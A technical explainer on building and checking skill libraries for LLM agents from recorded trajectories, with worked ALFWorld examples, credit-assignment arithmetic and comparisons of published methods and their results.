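| 1 | A kitchen with cabinets, a fridge, a microwave and a dining table | nothing | go to fridge 1 | take(apple) |
| 2 | The fridge is closed | nothing | open fridge 1 | take(apple) |
| 3 | The fridge contains a cup and an egg | nothing | go to diningtable 1 | take(apple) |
| 4 | The table has an apple on it, among other things | nothing | take apple 1 from diningtable 1 | take(apple) |
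| 5 | The agent has picked up the apple | apple 1 | go to microwave 1 | heat(apple) |
| 6 | The microwave is closed | apple 1 | heat apple 1 with microwave 1 | heat(apple) |
| 7 | The apple is hot | apple 1 | go to fridge 1 | place(apple, fridge) |
| 8 | The fridge is open and contains a cup and an egg | apple 1 | put apple 1 in/on fridge 1 | place(apple, fridge) |

Here, walking to a place is part of the skill the agent performs there. *O3D* (2023), a method that extracts skills from recorded attempts, divides steps between skills in the same way. Its heat skill can use only "go to" and "heat", and its put skill can use "go to", "open" and "put".

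The agent goes to the fridge twice, first to look for the apple and later to put it away. HeaP's shortcut could easily mislabel the first visit as "place", because step 1 has no previous label and the task names the fridge as the destination. The label is wrong because the agent isn't holding anything yet.

The shortcut suits web forms better than household games, because a web form still shows "Boston" in the "From" box several steps later, while ALFWorld's observations don't normally include what the agent is holding. *StateAct*'s prompts solve this problem by listing the goal, the agent's location and its inventory at every step. Ordinary code can also track the location and inventory from the agent's actions and the game's replies.

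In ALFWorld, a program could also do the labelling, because each of the three skills ends with a recognisable action ("take", "heat" or "put"). The program can give all the steps up to and including each of these actions the label of the skill it ends. For this trajectory, the result matches the table exactly. The rule fails if the demonstrator picks up the wrong object or puts something down along the way. It also doesn't work for websites, where often no single action ends a skill, so a model has to do the labelling.

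### The exemplars from the apple trajectory

The planner's exemplar has the task and the description of the kitchen as its input. Its output is take(apple), heat(apple), place(apple, fridge).

A label's arguments should contain only information that the planner will have when it writes the plan. The first four steps should therefore not be labelled take(apple, diningtable 1), even though the apple was on that table. A model with the whole trajectory in its prompt has access to the apple's location, but the planner has to write its plan before the search. An exemplar that included the table would teach the planner to guess a location.

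The eight steps also give eight skill exemplars, and each skill needs one more that ends in DONE, which makes eleven. The exemplars for heat(apple) are:

| Observation | Holding | Earlier actions in this skill | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has picked up apple 1 | apple 1 | none | go to microwave 1 |
| Microwave 1 is closed | apple 1 | go to microwave 1 | heat apple 1 with microwave 1 |
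| Apple 1 is hot | apple 1 | go to microwave 1; heat apple 1 with microwave 1 | DONE |

Skill labels are best written as plain lines of text in the prompt. Converting *StateAct*'s prompts to JSON lowered a GPT-3.5 model's success rate on ALFWorld from 77% to 59%, although the same change lowered the success rate of a ReAct prompt by less than one percentage point.

The thoughts in the original trajectory need editing. The first one sets out the whole plan, including the heating and the trip back to the fridge. If it stays in the exemplars for take(apple), the agent may continue past the end of that skill. Later thoughts help the labelling model, because the agent states its next goal at steps 5 and 7, where the new skills begin.

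Suppose the new task is "heat some apple and put it on countertop". The planner has to change only the last entry, to place(apple, countertop), and the exemplars for taking and heating apply unchanged. After heating the apple, the agent should walk to a countertop and put it down. In a logged game from *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025), an agent likewise heads for a countertop right after heating an egg.

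However, none of the exemplars for placing shows the agent opening anything, because the fridge was already open at step 7. The agent had opened it at step 2 while looking for the apple. If a new task involves putting something in a closed fridge or drawer, the agent has no example to follow. The builder therefore needs a second demonstration in which the destination is still closed when the agent comes to place the object.

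### A boundary error and its symptoms

Suppose the labelling model marks step 5, "go to microwave 1", as take(apple). The shortcut can easily cause this mistake, because the previous label is take(apple) and steps 1 and 3 were also moves with that label. The exemplars for taking then include one in which the agent already has the apple but walks to the microwave before stopping. Heating is left with a single action, which begins with the agent already at the microwave.

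The first symptom is that the agent wastes steps. When the task is to cool an apple, it picks up the apple and walks to the microwave before going to the fridge.

The second symptom is worse. If another demonstration has the right labels, the agent may finish taking the apple while still at the table. The heat skill then starts there, but its exemplars only show an agent standing at a microwave. The agent writes "heat apple 1 with microwave 1" from across the room, the game replies that nothing happens, and the agent may repeat the action until it runs out of steps.

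This failure would appear in the log under the heat skill. Before adding more heating exemplars or rewording the instructions, it is better to check whether the skill started in a situation that its exemplars cover.

A fault inside a skill can also slow the agent down without making it fail, so a test that counts only successes will miss it. *SkillMaster* (Yang, Piao and colleagues, 2026), a system that trains agents to edit their own skills, tests each proposed change by running related tasks with and without it. Its score rewards both success and finishing in fewer steps.

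Code can catch the error at step 5 before the exemplars go into a prompt. Each segment should end with the action that completes its skill, so a segment labelled take(apple) that ends with "go to microwave 1" must be wrong.

For websites, a person can check the skill boundaries by reading them. Even if a labelling model were right 95% of the time at each step, independently, about a third of eight-step demonstrations would contain at least one error (1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34). A demonstration with three skills has two internal boundaries, so twenty such demonstrations have only forty, which a person can read quickly.

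### Where the list of skills comes from

HeaP depends on someone knowing which skills to name. In *SteP*, the later version of HeaP, Sodhi, Branavan and colleagues (2023) chose skills for WebArena by grouping requests that work in the same way, such as searching through orders and listing products. The resulting 14 skills covered at least 50 of 170 kinds of request. They count this manual work as a limitation because finding the shared subtasks and writing the prompts both require domain knowledge. They leave discovering skills automatically from demonstrations or experience to future work.

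The builder also has to decide how broad each skill should be. HeaP's FILL_TEXT works on almost any site, including those that require picking from a list of suggestions after typing. Its skills for WebArena are narrower, such as finding a commit or searching for an issue on GitLab. A narrow skill can include more advice about a particular site, but fewer demonstrations will contain examples of it.

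A fixed list can also make missing skills hard to notice. HeaP's labelling prompt allows only the labels on the list, so a step that fits none of them still gets one and becomes a wrong example in that skill's prompt. Adding an "other" label would fix this, and the steps given that label would show which skills are missing.

A model can also propose the skills. In *SkillAct*, Liu, Choi and colleagues (2024) show that a language model can learn skills from just a few demonstrations in its prompt. Their approach can extend existing prompting methods, and it improved ReAct's performance on ALFWorld.

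## Finding skills in trajectories when no list exists

A builder who can't name the skills in advance can search the trajectories for behaviour that recurs across tasks or for actions that lead to progress. Skill Set Optimization (SSO; Nottingham and colleagues) relies mostly on recurrence, while SkillGen (Ding and colleagues) relies on progress. Both learn from the agent's own attempts, including some that only partly succeeded, so neither needs expert demonstrations.

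### Pairing similar stretches

In each round of SSO, the agent plays one episode with the skills found so far. A program then compares the new trajectory with earlier ones, proposes skills, and removes skills that haven't helped.

The program takes every stretch of two to five steps from the new trajectory and finds the most similar stretch of the same length in each of the last ten trajectories. It measures similarity with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that similar meanings get similar numbers. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings is close to 1 when the texts are alike, and the program averages this value over the observations and actions in the two stretches. A trajectory of 20 steps contains 19 + 18 + 17 + 16 = 70 stretches, so comparing it with ten earlier trajectories gives 700 pairs.

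Most of these pairs are useless as skills. To rank them, the program computes a score for each pair:

score = similarity + 0.1 × later reward + 0.01 × length

The later reward is the sum of the rewards that followed, with more distant rewards counting for less. For example, a two-step pair with a similarity of 0.95 and no reward scores 0.95 + 0 + 0.02 = 0.97. A four-step pair with a similarity of 0.90 and a later reward of 0.6 scores 0.90 + 0.06 + 0.04 = 1.00 and ranks higher. Reward and length therefore change the ranking only when pairs are about equally similar.

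Many pairs overlap, since a five-step stretch contains several shorter ones. The program looks for the non-overlapping set with the highest total score using a beam search, which builds several sets of pairs in parallel and keeps the best few at each stage. Each round's search includes the pairs chosen in earlier rounds as well as the new ones.

Adding up the scores probably favours short skills. Two two-step pairs scoring 0.97 each contribute 1.94 together, while one four-step pair covering the same steps contributes about 1.00. In the experiments, the chosen stretches averaged 2.64 steps in ScienceWorld and 2.95 in NetHack, a dungeon game, although the limit was five. A builder who wants longer skills could multiply each score by the length of the stretch.

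A language model then writes the skill from both stretches. It describes what they have in common, then writes a numbered list of instructions and one target observation, which becomes the subgoal. Nottingham and colleagues tell it to write instructions that apply to both examples without mentioning either. Only this construction step uses a text-generating model, because they found such models less reliable and more expensive for finding and scoring the pairs.

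One ScienceWorld skill came from two trajectories, one starting in the art studio and the other in the greenhouse. In both, the agent went to the hallway and then the kitchen. The two kitchens held different things (a cup of lead in one, a cup of gallium in the other), but the model kept only what the trajectories shared. It wrote the subgoal "you move to the kitchen" and the instructions "go hallway" and "go kitchen".

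Two examples can also share an incidental detail. In NetHack, where the agent moves by typing letters, both trajectory segments used for one skill began with a key just to the northwest. The resulting instructions were still general: move to the key with whichever letter fits, then pick it up. The instructions in an earlier skill for picking up the same key were to move northeast, which is right only if the key is there.

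Other errors come from the target observation. One of the skills for measuring a melting point has the subgoal "it's not clear how to read that", which is the game's reply to a failed command. The model apparently found the same error message at the end of both stretches and wrote it down as the goal.

SSO only partly suits the apple trajectory from the previous section. "Go to microwave" followed by "heat apple" would match "go to microwave" followed by "heat egg" in another kitchen. The search for the apple would match poorly, because SSO pairs only stretches of equal length, and one agent may look in a fridge and on a table while another opens four cabinets. Nottingham and colleagues also warn that their similarity measure may work less well where observations contain distracting detail or where different sequences of small actions reach the same result.

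### Pruning by what happens next

Similar stretches of trajectory aren't always useful, so SSO also scores each skill by the rewards that follow its use. To track which skill is in use, Nottingham and colleagues ask the agent to copy out the subgoal it is pursuing, or write "none", before each action.

Whenever the agent names a skill, the program adds the rewards from that step onwards to the skill's total, multiplying each by 0.9 for every step of delay. If the agent names a skill three steps before a reward of 0.25, the total rises by 0.9³ × 0.25 ≈ 0.18. The program deletes any skill whose total is zero or less. It deleted most skills soon after creating them, and the agent tended to use the more recent ones.

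The agent correctly reported which skill it was using only about 70% of the time on the three subgoals that Nottingham and colleagues checked. If the agent doesn't report a good skill it used, that skill gets no reward, and if it reports the wrong skill, that skill can be deleted because another one failed. The subgoals could partly solve this problem because each is written as an observation the agent should see. For example, a program could search the game's replies for "you move to the kitchen" to confirm that the agent got there.

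Another weakness of the running total is that it credits any skill that comes before a reward, whether or not the skill helped. Once the total is positive, only negative rewards can remove the skill. This may be why the skill with the error message stayed in the library, with a total of 0.37 after nine uses. A sum also favours skills that the agent uses often. The kitchen skill had the highest total in its task, 5.06, but from 22 uses, while a skill for reading the thermometer had 0.66 from one. An average per use, with a minimum number of uses before any deletion, would be a fairer test.

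Nottingham and colleagues removed each part of the method in turn on a ScienceWorld task and a NetHack task. Every removal lowered performance, though the reduced versions still usually beat an agent with no skills. Pruning mattered slightly more than the other parts. One version dropped the similarity search and made a skill from the three steps before every reward, which lowered performance less than leaving reward out of the scores did. When an environment gives frequent rewards, making skills this way is therefore an easy first attempt.

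SSO relies mainly on rewards for partial success. It can run without them, but Nottingham and colleagues recommend that task designers include them.

### SkillGen's graph of actions

SkillGen also relies on partial success to work out which actions matter. The model that will later act as the agent makes six attempts at each training task, with at most ten steps per attempt. SkillGen discards invalid actions and any attempt that made no progress, then removes the numbers from object names, so that "open cabinet 5" becomes "open cabinet".

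It merges the remaining attempts into one graph for each domain, such as one type of household task. Every distinct action is a node, and an edge joins two actions if one came directly after the other in some attempt. Each edge stores the changes in progress seen on that transition:

P(aᵢ, aⱼ) = { pₜ₊₁ − pₜ : aₜ = aᵢ and aₜ₊₁ = aⱼ }

Here pₜ is the share of the task's subgoals that the agent has completed by step t. If the agent completed a subgoal on that transition in one attempt but not in another, the edge stores both values.

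In the task "heat some apple and put it on countertop", taking the apple, heating it, and putting it down each raise progress by a third. Going to the microwave and opening it don't raise progress, so both actions would look worthless if judged by progress alone.

### Credit for opening the microwave

Ding and colleagues solve this with temporal-difference learning, a method from reinforcement learning that passes the value of a reward back to the actions before it. The program repeatedly picks a random path through the graph, from a shared start node to a shared end node. For each transition on the path, it draws one of the stored changes in progress as the reward rₜ and adds a little random noise. It then computes how much better the step turned out than expected:

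δₜ = rₜ + γQ(aₜ₊₁) − Q(aₜ)

Q(a) is the current estimate of an action's value, and γ, a number below 1, discounts what comes later. Each action also has a trace, E(a), which records how recently the path passed through it. The program adds 1 to the trace of the current action and then updates every action whose trace is above zero:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + αδₜE(a)

E(a) ← γλE(a)

The learning rate α sets the size of each update, and λ sets how quickly the traces fade.

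The example below uses a simplified path of five actions with no noise. To keep the arithmetic simple, it sets α = 0.5, γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.5, so traces are multiplied by 0.45 at each step. All values start at 0. Progress at step t is measured before the action, so each reward is credited to the action that produced it.

| Action | Reward | δ | Q(take) | Q(go) | Q(open) | Q(heat) | Q(put) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
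| take apple | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.165 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| go to microwave | 0 | 0 | 0.165 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| open microwave | 0 | 0 | 0.165 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| heat apple | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.180 | 0.033 | 0.074 | 0.165 | 0 |
| put apple on countertop | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.187 | 0.048 | 0.108 | 0.239 | 0.165 |

The agent gets no reward when it performs "open microwave". One step later, when it heats the apple, the trace of "open microwave" has decayed from 1 to 0.45, so the action's value rises by 0.5 × 0.33 × 0.45 ≈ 0.074. When the agent puts the apple down, the trace is about 0.20, and the value rises by another 0.033.

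On the second pass, "open microwave" gains value in another way, from the value of the next action. Suppose the traces start again from zero. The reward for opening the microwave is still 0, but heating now has a value of 0.239, so δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0.239 − 0.108 ≈ 0.107. The value of "open microwave" rises to about 0.16 before the agent has heated anything on this pass.

At the end, the program sets negative values to zero and divides each value by the total, so the credits add up to 1. After one pass, "open microwave" has 0.108 out of 0.747, or 14% of the credit.

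The definition of the edges can also be read as measuring progress after each action. The gain from heating would then belong to the edge from "open microwave" to "heat apple", and "open microwave" would receive it directly. Every reward would move back one action, and the final "put apple on countertop" would get little credit for finishing the task. Anyone who rebuilds the method has to choose between the two readings first.

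Ding and colleagues use milder settings than the illustration, with α = 0.05, γ = 0.95 and λ = 0.9. They run up to 500 rounds of updates, stopping early if the values settle. They don't reset the traces between paths because they want to reinforce actions that are useful across many of them. As a side effect, the last actions of one path receive some credit for the first rewards of the next, although the two are unrelated. With these settings, a trace keeps 85.5% of its strength at each step, so the spillover could be considerable. Resetting the traces is standard practice and easy to try.

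### What a SkillGen skill contains

A skill in SkillGen is one action plus the actions that came before and after it in the graph, ranked by credit. In tasks where the agent has to examine something under a lamp, for example, the skill for "go to desk" lists "check valid actions" as the usual action before it and "use desklamp" as the usual next one. This is narrower than a skill as defined so far, because it has no subgoal and doesn't show when it is finished. Each prompt also includes a longer example, called a "golden segment", which is the attempt in that domain that made the most progress, with its invalid steps removed.

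The graph contains actions without their circumstances, so it can merge actions that serve different purposes. For example, it has a single "go to fridge" node, with one value and one list of next actions, whether the agent goes there to look for the apple or to put it away.

A skill's suggested next step can be wrong for the task. In one ALFWorld game, the agent had to put two pepper shakers in a drawer. The suggested step after "go to countertop" was to take a soap bottle, but the agent ignored it and went on to find a pepper shaker. In ScienceWorld, a skill learned from a butterfly egg, with the steps "focus on butterfly egg" and then "pick up butterfly egg", still fitted a task about a blue jay's egg.

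### Does the credit help?

Ding and colleagues compared SkillGen, which uses credit assignment, with a version that selects short stretches of actions using only the raw changes in progress. SkillGen had the higher success rate with all three models in all three environments, by 2.3 to 16.8 percentage points and by 6.5 on average.

The largest gain with credit assignment was for GPT-4o-mini in ScienceWorld, where the success rate rose from 23.4% to 40.2%. But GPT-4o-mini scored 35.8% there with the golden segment alone, so the version without credit assignment may have lacked that segment too, in which case the comparison overstates the effect of credit assignment. The consistent gains across nine combinations are better evidence than the size of any one gain.

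With Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, choosing paths at random worked better than favouring paths with more progress, with success rates of 55.2% against 53.0% in ALFWorld and 31.2% against 27.6% in BabyAI. More attempts per task didn't help much. In ALFWorld, the same model's success rate was 53.7% with three attempts, 55.2% with six and 51.4% with twelve.

### Removing the subgoal labels

SkillGen needs a measure of progress, so someone still has to list each task's subgoals, even though nobody lists the skills. Ding and colleagues took their measure from AgentBoard, an existing set of agent tests in which people have already written the subgoals as text patterns. For "put a clean soapbar in countertop", the agent has to see a soap bar, pick it up and clean it, and a program checks the game's replies for each of these steps.

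To test how much this matters, Ding and colleagues rebuilt the graphs from only fully successful attempts, without subgoal labels. The table compares the success rates, in percent, with those of Synapse, which puts the three most relevant successful trajectories into the prompt in full.

| Environment | Model | Synapse, whole demonstrations | SkillGen without labels | SkillGen with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
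| ALFWorld | Qwen2.5-7B | 19.4 | 50.1 | 55.2 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-Turbo | 47.0 | 52.2 | 53.8 |
| ALFWorld | GPT-4o-mini | 17.8 | 14.2 | 29.8 |
| BabyAI | Qwen2.5-7B | 28.6 | 32.1 | 31.2 |
| BabyAI | Qwen-Turbo | 38.4 | 36.6 | 45.5 |
| BabyAI | GPT-4o-mini | 38.4 | 43.8 | 41.1 |
| ScienceWorld | Qwen2.5-7B | 5.5 | 18.9 | 23.4 |
| ScienceWorld | Qwen-Turbo | 10.1 | 10.0 | 11.1 |
| ScienceWorld | GPT-4o-mini | 32.4 | 32.4 | 40.2 |

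Ding and colleagues write that SkillGen beats strong baselines such as Synapse even without the labels. Their figures support that in five of the nine combinations. In one the two methods tie, in another SkillGen is behind by a tenth of a point, and in the remaining two it is clearly behind. The worst case is GPT-4o-mini in ALFWorld, where removing the labels halved the success rate and left it below that of whole demonstrations. With labels, SkillGen beat Synapse everywhere. (For GPT-4o-mini in BabyAI without labels, the paper gives 41.1% in one place and 43.8% in another. Either is above Synapse.)

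In the worst case, GPT-4o-mini on ALFWorld, the share of actions that the game accepted fell from 83.6% to 47.8% without the labels. Something in the label-free prompt seems to have led the model to write invalid commands, though the results don't show what. A shortage of successful attempts to learn from probably doesn't explain the result. GPT-4o-mini solved only 1.5% of games with no examples in its prompt, but Qwen2.5-7B solved even fewer, 0.8%, and lost only five points without the labels. A builder without subgoal labels should compare the library with plain demonstrations before relying on it.

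### Cutting with a model, then merging

A language model can also split trajectories into skills. The hard part is choosing how long each skill should be. Making every step its own skill gives the agent nothing beyond single actions, while a skill that spans the whole trajectory works only for the task it came from.

One way to choose skills between whole demonstrations and single steps is to look for the shortest description of the data, counting both the library and the trajectories written in terms of it. Suppose there are twenty demonstrations of eight steps each, and each step stored in the library and each reference to a skill counts as one unit. Storing every demonstration whole takes 160 units for the library and 20 for the references, or 180 in total. Storing thirteen kinds of action as single-step skills takes 13 + 160 = 173. Storing six skills with a combined sixteen steps, and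 using three skills per demonstration, takes 16 + 60 = 76.

*Language-guided Skill Learning with Temporal Variational Inference* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) builds this idea into a method called LAST. LAST trains a neural network, but its first stage is a prompt. GPT-4 receives the goal and the list of actions, without observations, and divides the actions into segments of at most five. The network then learns which neighbouring segments to merge into longer skills. It cannot split a segment, which greatly reduces the number of possible divisions. A term in the training objective rewards short descriptions, as in the count above.

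For the task of putting a microwaved apple slice on a black table, GPT-4 divided 44 actions into thirteen segments. Three were "navigate to microwave" steps 1, 2 and 3, which belong together. In the segment for heating the apple, GPT-4 left out the action of closing the microwave door, although the prompt required every action to appear in its original order. A few lines of code can catch such omissions by joining the segments and comparing the result with the original trajectory.

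The merging helped. Fu and colleagues gave the same GPT-4 segments to an older method that turns them into skills without merging. It averaged 36% against LAST's 43% on new BabyAI tasks, and 46% against 52% on short household subtasks in ALFRED, the 3D simulator from which ALFWorld's text games derive. A builder who only writes prompts could imitate the second stage by asking a model to propose merges and accepting those that reduce the description length across all the demonstrations.

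In an earlier paper, *Skill Induction and Planning with Latent Language*, Sharma, Torralba and Andreas (2022) had people describe the subtasks in words for only 10% of the demonstrations, without marking where each subtask began. Their program alternates between two steps. Given a sequence of descriptions, it finds the boundaries that make the recorded actions most likely. Given the boundaries, a separate model predicts the descriptions for the unannotated demonstrations. After each round, the program retrains its models on the result.

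For the boundaries, the program works from the start of the trajectory. Let best(n, m) be the score of the best way to divide the first n actions among the first m descriptions. Then

best(n, m) = max over i < n of [ best(i, m − 1) + log P(actions i + 1 to n | description m) ]

This method finds the best set of skill boundaries for the whole trajectory, including boundaries that only later actions make clear. HeaP's step-by-step labelling shortcut can't use later actions in this way. The method requires a model that can assign probabilities to actions, which some commercial language models don't provide.

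### Skills that branch

So far, every discovered skill has been a fixed sequence of steps. Such a sequence fails when the situation differs from the recorded one, for example when an agent following the exemplars from the apple trajectory finds the fridge closed.

*Lifting Traces to Logic* (Shao, Yin and colleagues, 2026) turns trajectories into small programs with conditions and loops. A language model first divides the demonstrations by subgoal. It then writes a program for each segment that reproduces the recorded actions, and merges the programs that share a subgoal. If one demonstration opens the fridge and another doesn't, the model looks for a condition that explains the difference, such as whether the fridge is closed, and adds a branch for it. Other operations replace a particular object, such as an apple, with a parameter, or a repeated search of several places with a loop.

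To check a program, Shao and colleagues run it against the recorded observations and count the points in the demonstrations from which it reproduces the demonstrator's next actions. They look for the program π that maximises

(number of such points) − λ × (length of π)

which is another form of the trade-off between coverage and brevity. When merging two programs, they keep the result only if it covers more than the old program did. The check needs no replay of the environment, which makes it suitable for websites and other settings that a builder can't reset to an earlier state.

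The programs can also grow during use. When a skill fails, it returns the condition that stopped it, for example that the fridge is still closed. The agent then plans a way around the problem. If the plan works, it becomes a provisional branch of the program, and the branch becomes permanent once it has consistently fixed the same failure.

Skills stored as parameterised scripts without conditions can be worse than no skills at all. In ALFWorld with GPT-4o, ReAct prompting without a library solved 85.8% of games, while a method that stores such scripts solved 70.6%. Text descriptions of workflows did better, at 91.3%, because the model could adapt them to the situation. The branching programs reached 98.0%.

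Some of that gain came from learning during the test. Without the branches added then, the programs solved 93.5% of tasks, against 88.6% for text workflows built only from the demonstrations. In a simulated web shop, programs without those branches did slightly worse than the text workflows, 30.5% to 32.2%. Conditions seem to help most where the demonstrations show the relevant variations. Shao and colleagues had two demonstrations of each task type for ALFWorld, but only one purchase for the shop. They also supply the terms from which the model builds its conditions, such as "contains" and "locates", so here too a person provides part of the structure.

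### Choosing between a fixed list and discovery

Nottingham et al., Ding et al. and Shao et al. didn't compare a discovered library with one planned by a person for the same agent. The closest evidence comes from Sharma et al., who measured how often their model predicted a subtask's actions exactly. With descriptions for 10% of the demonstrations, it was right 56% of the time. Describing all of them raised this only to 58%, but giving it the true boundaries between subtasks raised it to 65%. They trained a small model themselves, so the size of these effects may differ for a prompted agent. Even so, if a person can see where the skills begin and end, those boundaries are worth using.

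A fixed list is the better choice when the kinds of step are familiar and each has a recognisable end, as on a booking site or in ALFWorld. It needs only a few demonstrations, whereas SSO can find a skill only after the agent has done something similar in at least two trajectories. A fixed list also gives the planner a stable set of skill names. SSO's names change between rounds as it adds and removes skills, and SkillGen's skills have no subgoals that a planner could put into a plan.

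Discovery helps more when the environment has rules that a person wouldn't think to write down. In ScienceWorld, for example, the agent has to "focus" on the thermometer and on the substance before melting it. Agents without skills often got stuck at such points, apologising and then repeating the same invalid action. SSO found the rule because focusing came before rewards. Such methods need many attempts in an environment where failure does little harm, and some signal of partial success. A simulator usually meets both conditions, but a live shop usually doesn't, because every failed attempt there may leave an order or a message behind.

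Even without a signal of partial success, a model can propose segments, as in LAST's first stage, and a person can check them. Writing subgoal patterns for a few dozen tasks may take no longer than checking the segments, and the patterns can later be used to detect when a skill has finished.

The two approaches also combine well. A builder can label the demonstrations with a short list and run discovery only on the steps labelled "other", or run discovery first and edit its output into a list. For the melting task, three of the six highest-rated skills (reaching the kitchen, heating the substance and reading the thermometer) could go into the list almost as they are. The other three would need editing, because two have the same subgoal, focusing on the thermometer, and the third has an error message as its subgoal.

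## What to store for each skill, and how to check an entry

To turn part of a trajectory into a library entry, the builder has to add what the recording leaves out: when to use the skill, when not to use it, which details can change, and how to recognise success. Mistakes at this stage can make the agent perform worse than it would with no library. In *WEBXSKILL* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 solved 59.7% of 154 WebArena tasks without skills and 69.5% with the library, but only 55.2% with a library built without test-running each skill before adding it.

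### The fields of an entry

A planner often has to choose a skill by its name and one-line description alone. If these are vague, it picks the wrong skill or none. The storage rules in *OpenKAGE* (2026), a system whose agents share skills for mining and crafting, recommend a concrete intent such as "when smelting iron ore" rather than "mining".

The subgoal works best when it describes a state the agent can observe, such as "the agent is holding a hot apple". Without such a subgoal, the agent may stop too early or carry on into the next skill's work.

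Starting conditions keep the agent from using a skill too soon. *Skill-as-Pseudocode* (Li, Zang and colleagues, 2026) describes an ALFWorld agent that had to put a hot mug in a cabinet but tried to heat the mug before picking it up. The game returned a message that nothing happened.

Arguments mark the values that change from task to task. In another of these games, the agent had to cool a pan but copied "pot 1" from the skill's example.

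The worked actions show the exact wording of each command. The mug agent later wrote "move mug 1 to microwave 1 (place inside)", and the game couldn't parse the words in brackets.

An agent can use a completion test to decide when to stop, and smaller tests along the way to notice a failed step. In *Learning by Doing*, Chalef, Evans and colleagues (2026) describe a commercial service from their company, Zep, that writes skills from recorded attempts. Its ALFWorld entry for cooling an item pairs most steps with an expected observation, such as "The item is picked up". One of these observations, that the cooling appliance is closed when the agent reaches it, is doubtful. It was presumably true in the recordings but won't be if the agent has already opened the fridge.

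The last field lists cases where the agent must not use the skill. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) puts such limits first among its 17 practices for writing skills, and *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026) warns that a skill whose assumptions don't match the task can mislead an agent.

### A complete entry for heating an object

This illustrative entry for ALFWorld combines the apple trajectory with the mistakes from the mug game.

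| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Name | heat |
| Description | Heat an object that the agent is already holding |
| Subgoal | The agent is holding {object}, and {object} is hot |
| Argument from the planner | {object}: the kind of thing to heat, such as "apple" |
| Values from the current state | {item}: the full name in the inventory, such as "apple 1"; {microwave}: the full name in the room description, such as "microwave 1" |
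| Starting conditions | The agent is holding {item}. The room has a microwave. The agent can be anywhere in the room. |
| Instructions | 1. If the agent is not at {microwave}: go to {microwave}. 2. heat {item} with {microwave}. Keep hold of the item throughout. |
| Exemplar A | Holding apple 1, at the dining table: go to microwave 1 |
| Exemplar B | Holding apple 1, at the closed microwave: heat apple 1 with microwave 1 |
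| Exemplar C | Holding mug 2, at the open microwave: heat mug 2 with microwave 1 |
| Completion test | The latest reply confirms that the agent heated {item}. Output DONE. |
| Do not use when | The agent isn't holding the object (use take first); the object is already hot; the task is to cool or clean it |
| If nothing happens | Check the inventory, the location and the spelling of both names. Change the command before trying again. After two failures, stop and report the reason. |
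| Source | The trajectories behind the exemplars, and the version of the game |

The planner supplies only "apple", and ordinary code can fill in "apple 1" from the inventory, which prevents the error with the pot.

Exemplars A and C start in different places, so they cover both an agent that has just picked something up across the room and one that is already at the microwave.

The game version matters because commands change between versions. The trajectories in *StateAct*'s prompts use "put" to place an object, but the version Li and colleagues used accepts only "move". One of the skills they collected still had an example with "put", so an agent that followed it would have failed.

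The Zep entry is much broader. It covers finding the item, cooling it, putting it away and reporting that the task is complete, so it is a procedure for a whole task type. An agent can follow it from start to finish but can't easily reuse its last steps for a heating task.

### Exemplars, instructions and code

An exemplar shows exactly how to write a command, but the model may copy details that don't apply. An instruction is shorter and covers more situations, but the model has to turn it into an action. Code carries out several steps in one model call, but it can break when the situation differs from the one its author had in mind.

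Wang, Wu and colleagues compared two of these forms by storing each web skill in both. A WebXSkill entry has a name, a description, typed parameters, a pattern for the web addresses where it applies, and a list of actions, each with a sentence of guidance. For example, the actions for searching a shop are to click the search box, type the query and click the "Search" button.

In grounded mode, the agent calls the skill with a query such as "laptop", and a program performs all three actions. In guided mode, the agent receives the same steps as text and performs them itself. The table gives success rates in percent on the 154 WebArena tasks.

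| Model | No skills | Grounded (program) | Guided (text) | Agent chooses the mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 59.7 | 69.5 | 68.8 | 66.2 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 45.5 | 48.7 | 53.9 | 42.2 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | not reported | 59.1 | 57.8 | not reported |
| Qwen3.5-9B | not reported | 44.2 | 49.4 | not reported |

Wang, Wu and colleagues conclude that stronger models do better with programs and weaker ones with guidance. The claim about stronger models is less certain on these tasks, because GPT-5 completed only one more task with programs than with guidance. Its gap was wider on WebVoyager, a set of tasks on live websites, where it scored 86.1% with programs and 82.7% with guidance. The smallest model benefited more clearly from guidance, scoring 84.9% on WebVoyager compared with 71.9% with programs.

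Letting the agent choose was the worst option for both models tested this way. They picked the program more than 96% of the time, and Qwen3.5-122B scored lower than it did with no skills. A builder should therefore test both modes and set one in advance for each model.

Guidance also lets the agent make up for steps missing from a skill. In one guided run, the agent had to change a shipping address, but the skill had no step for the drop-down list of states. The agent noticed that the state was still wrong and selected New York itself. The text helps even in grounded mode, where removing the step-by-step guidance lowered GPT-5's score from 69.5% to 60.4%.

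In ALFWorld, code has beaten text by only a little. *SKILL-DISCO* (Guo, Qi and colleagues, 2026) turned trajectories into Python functions that branch on what the agent observes. GPT-4o, which wrote its actions as code, solved 96.3% of 134 games without skills, 97.0% with the skills as written procedures and 99.3% with the functions, a difference of three games between the last two. Shao and colleagues found that scripts without conditions did worse than text in the same environment, so the branches may matter more than storing the skills as code.

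Skill-as-Pseudocode is a compromise between prose and code. Li and colleagues started from 500 prose skills, 37 of them for ALFWorld. Their program groups passages that seem to describe the same procedure, and a model drafts a typed contract for each group, listing when to use the procedure, its inputs and outputs, and what must be true before and after.

Ordinary code then applies four checks to each contract:

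- Coverage: the words in the contract appear in the passages it came from.
- Binding: each passage contains something that could fill each required input.
- Replacement: a call to the procedure can take the place of the passage without breaking the document.
- Risk: the scripts contain no undeclared dangerous operations, such as deleting files.

Of 149 drafts, 49 passed. Most of the others failed the binding check, usually because the group mixed different procedures. Li and colleagues also made 90 deliberately wrong contracts, and two passed. Both were made by swapping the verb or object in a real contract, which leaves most of the wording unchanged.

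When the agent looks up a skill, it receives the concrete commands first, then the contract. With GPT-4o mini, the agent won 82 of 402 games (134 games, played three times each) using the new library and 47 using the original prose. It also used 23% fewer input tokens with the new library. Both success rates are low, and the prose library's developers reported 93.6% on the same games with GPT-5-Codex. Rewriting prose is probably most useful for weak models, which have more trouble extracting the right command from a long document.

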